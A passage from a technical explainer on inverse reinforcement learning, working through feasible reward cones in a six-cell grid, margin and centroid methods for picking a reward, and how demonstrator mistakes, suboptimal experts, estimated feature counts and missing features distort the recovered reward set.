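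In the grid, the essential unit normals are (−1, 0) and (0.9304, −0.3665). The smallest margin, t, is largest when the two margins are equal and w1 is at its limit of −1. This gives −w0 = 0.9304·w0 + 0.3665, so w is about (−0.19, −1) and t is about 0.19. This w lies on the wedge's bisector, and its grey penalty is 5.27 times its white penalty.

Redundant rows don't affect the result as long as all rows have length 1. A redundant unit normal is a nonnegative combination of the others with coefficients that add up to at least 1, so its margin can't be smaller than the smallest of theirs. Rows of zeros do affect the result, because they require 0 ≥ t. If the program keeps the grid's nine zero rows, it returns t = 0 even though the cone has an interior.

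If t is 0 after removing the zero rows, no weight vector satisfies all the inequalities strictly, so the cone is flat. This typically happens because the teacher used two tied actions with different counts or because some of the data are wrong. The program may then return the zero vector, which the learner shouldn't use. One can separate the equations from the inequalities, project the remaining normals and maximize t again subject to the equations. In the example with four rooms, the equation is x = 0 and the projected normals are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1). The program now returns (0, 1, −1) with t = 1.

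A positive t does not prove that the demonstrations were sufficient. A demonstrated path from state 5 gives the cone w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0, whose best-centered vector is (−0.414, −1), with t = 0.41. Its grey penalty is only 2.41 times the white one, so the learner takes the shortcut from state 2. The margin is larger than before because this demonstration constrains the weights less.

The result depends on the units of the features, as the cone's share of volume does. If the grey cell is coded as 10, the program returns (−0.78, −1). The grey cell's reward is then −10, or 12.9 times the white penalty, although the behavior is the same.

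### Margins summed over states

Like the convex program described earlier, Ng and Russell's heuristic in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* maximizes the policy's total margin over the next-best actions. It subtracts an L1 penalty from this margin, equal to λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The margin term favors rewards under which mistakes lose more value in total, and the penalty favors small and simple rewards.

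A large sum can hide a state with no margin at all. Write the weights in the grid as (−p, −g), where p is the white penalty and g the grey one. Inside the cone, the sum over the five non-terminal states is

4.149·p + min(0.6561·p, g − 2.539·p)

where the last term is the margin in state 2. With no L1 penalty and both weights between −1 and 1, the maximum is at (−0.394, −1). This vector is on the boundary, and the learner has no preference between the detour and the shortcut. Raising p from 0.313 to 0.394 reduces the margin in state 2 from 0.205 to zero but adds 0.336 in the other four states, so the sum goes up.

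The L1 penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. If it applies to the rewards of all six cells, values of λ below 0.32 still give the boundary vector. Values between 0.32 and 0.59 give (−0.313, −1), which is inside the cone, and higher values give the zero reward. If the penalty applies only to the two weights, the solution goes directly from the boundary vector to zero at about λ = 1.17. Users of this method should therefore check the smallest margin of the result as well as the sum.

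### Margins over other policies

One can also compare the expert with a policy known to be bad. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) maximizes the difference in return between the expert and a suboptimal policy, such as one that picks every action with equal probability. This excludes the zero reward whenever some permitted reward gives the expert a higher return than the suboptimal policy. Kim and colleagues use the same idea and point out that it rules out rewards under which the two policies are equally good.

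Other ties can remain. In the grid, an agent that moves at random from state 2 has feature counts of about (5.98, 1.09), so the teacher's lead over it is 1.88·p + 1.09·g. Over the part of the cone with weights between −1 and 1, this lead is also largest at (−0.394, −1). Any linear objective with a unique solution over this region selects a point on the cone's boundary, because the solution must be a corner and the region's three corners are zero, (0, −1) and (−0.394, −1).

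Kim and colleagues also suggest requiring positive slack for actions that no demonstrator took, which moves the corners of the feasible region inside the original cone. If each constraint in the grid, written with a unit normal, must hold with a margin of at least 0.05, the weights that maximize the lead over the random policy are (−0.34, −1). No weights satisfy a required margin above 0.19.

Max-margin methods replace the single bad policy with a growing list. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024), which follow Abbeel and Ng, describe the procedure. The program picks the weights that maximize the expert's lead over the best policy on the list, finds an optimal policy for these weights, adds it to the list and repeats. A limit on the size of the weights keeps the lead finite. For example, their absolute values may sum to at most 1. *Goal completion*, a blog post on the same set-up,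 also uses this limit.

In the grid, starting from state 2 with only "wander on white forever" on the list, the steps are:

| Round | Weights | Optimal policy for these weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0) | go to the grey cell and stay |
| 2 | (−0.5, −0.5) | take the shortcut |
| 3 | (−0.099, −0.901) | take the detour |

The third policy matches the teacher's, so the program stops. The final weights lie inside the cone, with a grey penalty 9.1 times the white one. The procedure is practical when there are too many policies to list, but it compares returns only from the chosen starting state. If that had been state 5, these comparisons would not have distinguished between weights that favor the detour from state 2 and weights that favor the shortcut.

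### The average reward

Lazzati and Metelli sort methods for using the feasible set by how they handle risk. Some use any reward in the set, which works only if that reward carries over to new environments. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the set, which can be overly cautious and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimize the average loss.

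The return of a policy is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. The learner therefore only has to plan once, with the centroid of the set. The cone is unbounded, so it has no centroid until one cuts it off somewhere. In the grid, the part of the cone with weights between −1 and 1 is a triangle with its centroid at (−0.131, −0.667), where the grey penalty is 5.08 times the white one. The centroid of a convex set lies inside it, so this choice also avoids the boundary.

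Lazzati and Metelli's own centroid doesn't use features, and they bound the set of rewards by limiting values and advantages. After rescaling, the average reward in each state the expert visits is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action. The learner can read this off the demonstrations without a model of the environment. They prove that an optimal policy for this reward is also optimal under the expert's true reward in the same environment.

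The rescaling assumes a process that never ends. In the grid, a learner that gets 1 for each correct move would avoid the exit, because moving back and forth between states 3 and 4 earns 1 every second turn forever. Subtracting 1 from all the rewards solves this, since copying the teacher then earns 0 and every other move in a visited state earns −1.

Without features, the reward is tied to moves and positions. Suppose the grey color moves from state 1 to state 4. The best path under the centroid is still 2→5→4→3→0, which now leads through grey and scores −11.39 under the teacher's weights of (−1, −10). A learner with feature weights of (−0.19, −1) would go through state 1 and score −2.71. Lazzati and Metelli found a similar effect in simulations on a grid of 100 cells. After they reversed the effect of the arrow moves, the planned policy tended to replay the expert's actions. This is reasonable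 if nothing else is known, but it gives up the advantage of features that keep their meaning on a new map.

### What the choice assumes

Each method adds an assumption that the behavior doesn't support by itself:

| Method | Grey penalty as a multiple of the white one | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of margins, no penalty | 2.539 (boundary) | mistakes are costly in total |
| Largest sum of margins, moderate penalty on all cells | 3.195 | the same, with small rewards |
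| Largest lead over a random policy | 2.539 (boundary) | the teacher does far better than chance |
| Average weights in the square | 5.08 | all weights in the square are equally likely |
| Largest smallest margin | 5.27 | no comparison is close |
| Largest lead over the best rival policy | 9.1 | the teacher clearly beats every alternative |

All the weights inside the cone lead to the same behavior in the grid, but they can lead to different behavior in the closed corridor of ten cells. From the white cell beside the grey one, the teacher with weights (−1, −10) takes the long way to the exit, which is worth −6.13. The learners with ratios of 5.08, 5.27 and 9.1 do the same. The learner with a ratio of 3.195 goes through the grey cell and gets −10.81 under the teacher's weights, although its reward is consistent with everything the teacher did in the grid.

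A teacher with the weights (−1, −4) would instead go through grey in the corridor, and of the four learners, only the one with a ratio of 3.195 would do the same. It is therefore worth planning with several vectors from the cone to check whether they produce the same behavior before using a single one in a new environment.

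## Demonstrator mistakes and estimated feature counts

So far, the demonstrator has acted optimally and the observer has known the exact feature counts. Suppose instead that a person with the weights (−1, −4) makes two trips from state 2, taking the detour on the first and cutting through the grey cell by mistake on the second. The first trip gives w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, and the second adds w1 ≥ 2.539·w0. Only the ray w1 = 2.539·w0 with w0 ≤ 0 remains, and the true weights are not on it. If the person also bumps into the wall once in state 3, that move adds w0 ≥ 0. Both weights must then be zero, which leaves only the zero reward.

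If a mistake rules out the true weights, more correct trips can't restore them, which makes long demonstrations risky. Someone who makes a mistake on one move in a hundred has only about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 moves without one.

A mistake is harder to notice when nothing else in the demonstrations contradicts it. If the person takes the shortcut every time they start in state 2 and otherwise follows the policy, the observer gets the 23.5-degree wedge of weights that make the shortcut optimal. This wedge has an interior, like the cone from a flawless demonstration, but it excludes the true weights.

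### Telling a mistake from a tie

When moves contradict each other, the linear program that maximizes the smallest margin t returns t = 0. Some of the normals, multiplied by positive numbers, then add up to zero, and the solver returns those multipliers. The two trips from state 2 have normals (2.539, −1) and (−2.539, 1), which sum to zero, so the observer knows to review those two recordings.

The multipliers don't show which trip was the mistake, or whether there was one. A person with the weights (−1, −2.539) considers both routes equally good and could have made the same two trips without making a mistake. More trips can help tell these cases apart. If such a person picks a route at random each time, the chance of at most one shortcut in ten trips is about 1.1 percent, so nine detours and one shortcut suggest a mistake.

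A collapse to zero is clearer evidence of an error. Optimal behavior always leaves the demonstrator's own weights in the set, however many ties there are. So if the only weights left make all policies equally good, either the demonstrator had no preferences or there is an error in the demonstrations, the counts or the list of features.

### Three ways to soften the inequalities

The first remedy is to let the program violate inequalities but penalize the violations. It requires a·w ≥ m − ξ, where m is a positive margin and ξ ≥ 0 is a slack variable, and minimizes the sum of the slacks. Without the margin, the zero reward would be optimal because it would need no slack. Suppose nine trips take the detour and one takes the shortcut. On the ray where the routes tie, every trip needs a slack of m, for a total of 10m. If the weights favor the detour by m, only the shortcut trip needs slack, and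 the total is 2m, so the program selects weights that favor the detour. However, it returns a compromise instead of the set of all weights that explain the behavior, and a frequent mistake can outweigh the correct moves.

The second remedy is a limit ε on how much value a demonstration may lose relative to the optimum. The boundary then no longer passes through zero, so the unit of reward matters, because any behavior is within ε of optimal if the weights are small enough. Setting the white weight to −1 fixes the unit. If the detour is optimal and the shortcut loses at most 1.5, the grey penalty is between 2.539 and 4.21. The upper limit is new information, because optimal behavior in this grid never sets an upper limit on the grey penalty.

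Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study this effect with one optimal expert and several weaker ones. The observer knows a limit on how much each weaker expert loses compared with the optimal one. They give the example of a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and young talents. Each weaker expert limits how bad an action can be if that expert takes it and the optimal one avoids it. An expert who copies the optimal one adds no information. Neither does a loss limit of 1/(1 − γ) or more, because no policy can lose more than that when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Estimation also requires more samples than with a single expert.

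The third remedy is a probability model in which serious mistakes are rare but possible. In the Boltzmann model, one of three that Lazzati and Metelli consider, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q*/β), where Q* is its optimal action value. If the person takes the detour nine times as often as the shortcut, the detour's Q* must be higher by β·ln 9. With a white weight of −1, the grey penalty is then 4.98 if β = 1 and 3.76 if β = 0.5. The answer is precise, but it depends on β, which the observer has to assume.

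### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues published a method that uses the second remedy without an optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has a declared bound ε_k on how far their return falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward under which all demonstrators stay within their bounds. In the linear program for the normal cone, each demonstrator may therefore fall up to ε_k short of the upper limit set by v(s). To fix the unit, all rewards are nonnegative and add up to 1, and returns are averages per turn.

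The six-cell grid shows how imperfect demonstrators can reveal optimal behavior. Again set the white weight to −1, and let the true grey weight be −4. From state 2, one person takes the shortcut, which is worse than the detour by 1.315. Another bumps into the wall once and then takes the detour, which costs 0.590. Suppose both declare their losses exactly:

- The grey penalty can be at most 4, or the first person would lose more than 1.315.
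- It must be at least 2.539, or the shortcut would beat the second person's path by more than 0.590.

Every grey penalty in this range makes the plain detour optimal, although nobody demonstrated it.

The main assumption is that the declared bounds do not exclude any reward the method is meant to recover. If the second person declared a bound of 0.5, no grey penalty would fit, because the detour always beats their path by 0.590. If the first person declared a bound of 1, the range would be 2.539 to 3.65, which looks plausible but excludes the true weights. Bounds that are too high do less harm. If the second person declared a bound of 1, the lower limit would drop to 2.08, which would admit some weights that favor the shortcut.

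Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how much the truly optimal policy can lose under any reward that remains in the set. For the first, let d* be that policy's occupancy, and mix the demonstrators' occupancies and bounds in any fixed proportions to get d and ε. Then

loss ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where the first term adds up the differences in visits over all state-action pairs. This is useful if some mixture of demonstrators behaves almost optimally.

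The second guarantee does not need such a mixture. If the optimal policy loses more than δ under a wrong reward, the theorem requires a demonstrator and a right reward, meaning one that makes the optimal policy optimal. Under the right reward, the demonstrator's loss must be within δ of their bound. Under the wrong reward, the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator must be larger than under the right one. The demonstrator's total loss under the wrong reward is this lead plus the optimal policy's own loss. The sum exceeds the bound, so the method rejects the reward. If such a demonstrator exists for every such wrong reward, the optimal policy loses at most δ under all the rewards that remain. The bounds therefore have to be nearly exact, as in the grid example.

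The first experiment used a grid of 400 cells with 20 portals, some of which shorten the way to the goal. In one version, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The researchers recorded 100 paths of 40 moves per demonstrator and declared a bound of 0.1 for everyone. They compared the method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that makes the observed moves most probable. The table gives the optimal policy's loss under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps:

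| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| increasingly skilled | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| increasingly skilled | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| one portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| one portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most interesting, because none of these 20 demonstrators was close to optimal. However, a constant reward would also get a perfect score of 0, because every policy is optimal under it. The method discourages constant rewards by maximizing the demonstrators' lead over a bad policy, but the score alone doesn't show how well an agent would act on the learned reward.

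A small example from the paper shows why the older maximum-entropy method does poorly. There are two actions, and one demonstrator almost always takes the better one. Many others always take the worse one, with a declared bound of 1, which permits any behavior. These demonstrators don't change the feasible set because their constraints exclude nothing. But the maximum-entropy method fits all the data at once, so with enough of them it assigns the worse action a higher reward.

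In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool in 63.7 percent of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75.2 percent with all five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3 percent. So the method also works to some extent with a neural network, but the model still got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong even though the five demonstrators together covered every tool.

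In both experiments the researchers chose the demonstrators' gaps in knowledge, but with real people somebody has to estimate the bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while watching performance on validation data, but this heuristic doesn't guarantee that the true reward stays in the set.

### Estimated counts tilt the boundaries

Even with perfect demonstrations, the observer may have to estimate the feature counts. The slippery shortcut from the earlier example succeeds with probability 0.8, which gives w1 ≤ 2.375·w0. Suppose an observer who doesn't know this probability tries the move ten times and succeeds nine times. With an estimate of 0.9, the inequality becomes w1 ≤ 2.466·w0.

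The boundary has tilted by less than one degree, but a demonstrator's weights of (−1, −2.4) would now fall outside the cone. Ten tries have a 38 percent chance of giving at least nine successes, which is enough to exclude these weights. With 1,000 tries, the chance of excluding them falls to about 2 percent. If the estimate is too low instead, the boundary tilts the other way, and the cone includes weights that don't explain the detour.

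The same estimation error can tilt a boundary further when its normal is shorter. Suppose the estimated normal differs from the true normal a by a vector of length at most δ. The estimated inequality can then exclude a correct w only if a·w < δ|w|, where |w| is the length of w. With δ = 0.2 and the normal (2.539, −1), only weights within 4.2 degrees of the boundary can be wrongly excluded. For the shorter normal (−0.6561, 0), the range is 17.7 degrees. If the normal is shorter than the possible error, its direction is unknown, and the observer should drop the row.

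When δ is known, the observer can limit the weights to length 1 and require only that the estimated normal's product with w be at least −δ. This keeps all the true weights but also admits some wrong ones. The observer can loosen the bounds in Kim and colleagues' method in the same way. Their rewards are at most 1, so if the estimated visits are wrong by a total of η, a demonstrator's return changes by at most η, and adding η to the bound is enough. In the portal experiment, cutting off paths after 40 moves at a discount factor of 0.95 can leave out 13 percent of the discounted time. In the worst case, that error alone is larger than the declared bound of 0.1.

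### From errors in the model to errors in the set

Researchers have also asked how far the whole set of rewards can move when the model is slightly wrong. Metelli and others gave a first analysis in 2021 for processes without a fixed end, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave one for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Both start with a reward from the true set and construct a nearby reward that fits the estimated model. But the new reward can exceed the permitted range, so it may not belong to the estimated set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this. In their setting, a task has H steps, and every combination of state, action and step has its own reward between −1 and 1. They prove that

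distance between the sets ≤ 2ρ/(1 + ρ)

where ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps h, of

(H − h + 1) · (e + ‖p − p̂‖₁)

Here ‖p − p̂‖₁ is the total error in the next-state probabilities. The number e is 1 if the observer is wrong about whether the expert ever takes the action there, and 0 otherwise. A distance of 0.1 means that for every reward in one set, the other set contains a reward that differs by at most 0.1 in each entry.

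For example, suppose a task has ten steps, the probabilities have a total error of at most 0.01, and the observer knows which actions the expert uses. Then ρ is at most 0.1, and the sets are at most 0.18 apart. But if the observer is wrong about a single action in the first step, ρ is at least 10 and the bound is at least 1.82. The distance can never exceed 2, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing in this case. The bound doesn't depend on how often the expert takes an action, so an action taken once by mistake affects it as much as one taken regularly.

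The theorem does not cover the six-cell grid, where rewards depend only on the state. Metelli and colleagues show with an example that the distance can then be large however small the error is. Suppose the expert's action leads to a good state slightly more than half the time and otherwise to a bad one, while the alternative leads to each half the time. The expert's choice implies that the good state's reward is at least as high as the bad state's. If the observer estimates that the expert's action leads to the good state slightly less than half the time, the inequality flips, and the true and estimated reward sets are at least 1 apart. The half-space's normal is so short that a tiny error reverses it. In the six-cell grid, all the normals are long enough that small errors only tilt the boundaries. Requiring a minimum margin doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the estimated set empty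 in another of the paper's examples.

The number of samples needed to get within ε of the true set grows with 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. Metelli and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, and that trying every action equally often in every state is nearly as good as possible. Sampling every state is impractical when there are many, so *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) uses features of states and actions. Its error term depends on the number of features instead of the number of states, and on how well the data cover the features of the action in question.

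More recent papers often don't try to recover the whole set. Lazzati and Metelli estimate only its centroid. Kim and colleagues bound the distance in one direction, so that every reward their method keeps is close to one consistent with the optimal policy, up to a constant factor that depends on the environment. Whether the rewards they keep include the true one depends on the declared bounds.

### Sampled states

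A cone computed from a sample of continuous states can be too large, and the size of the error depends on which states are missing. In the six-cell grid, only state 2 supplies the inequality w1 ≤ 2.539·w0. Ten random draws from the five non-terminal states have an 11 percent chance of missing state 2, and the cone then contains (−1, −1), which favors the shortcut. In a continuous space, the decisive choices may occur in only a thousandth of all states. A sample of 1,000 states then misses them 37 percent of the time, and a sample of 3,000 misses them 5 percent of the time.

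Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm chooses demonstrations from the same sampled paths that define the cone. The algorithm therefore always finishes, but it can't detect a decisive state that is missing from the sample. The neural-network version of Kim and colleagues' method has a similar gap, because it checks the upper limit v(s) only for states and actions in the recorded data.

Missing states enlarge the cone. If the observer also estimates the feature counts, errors in the estimated normals tilt the cone's sides, so the result may be too large in one place and too small in another.

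### Missing features

When the observer omits a feature, the result can look like a demonstrator's mistake. For example, only the zero reward remained when color was left off the list. More often, some weighting of the remaining features still fits the behavior but explains it incorrectly.

Suppose cell 5 is in the shade, and the demonstrator minds shaded white cells less than other white cells. Their rewards are −1 for an ordinary white cell, −0.3 for the shaded one and −2 for the grey one. From state 2, the detour is worth −3.465 and the shortcut −3.61, so the demonstrator takes the detour. They also follow the familiar policy in the other states. An observer who records only white and grey computes the usual cone and concludes that the grey penalty is at least 2.539 times the white one, but it is only twice the penalty for an ordinary white cell. On a cloudy day, when cell 5 is an ordinary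 white cell, the demonstrator would take the shortcut, but an observer using any weights inside the cone would predict the detour.

The cone has an interior, the margin t is positive, and more demonstrations on sunny days confirm the result, so nothing in the computation reveals the missing feature. To detect it, the observer would have to watch the same person under different conditions. The shortcut on a cloudy day adds the constraint w1 ≥ 2.539·w0, which reduces the cone to a ray, just as a mistake or a tie would. If the person takes the detour whenever it is sunny and the shortcut whenever it is cloudy, a mistake or a tie becomes an unlikely explanation, and the observer can add a feature for shade. This removes the contradiction but gives the observer one more weight to learn.
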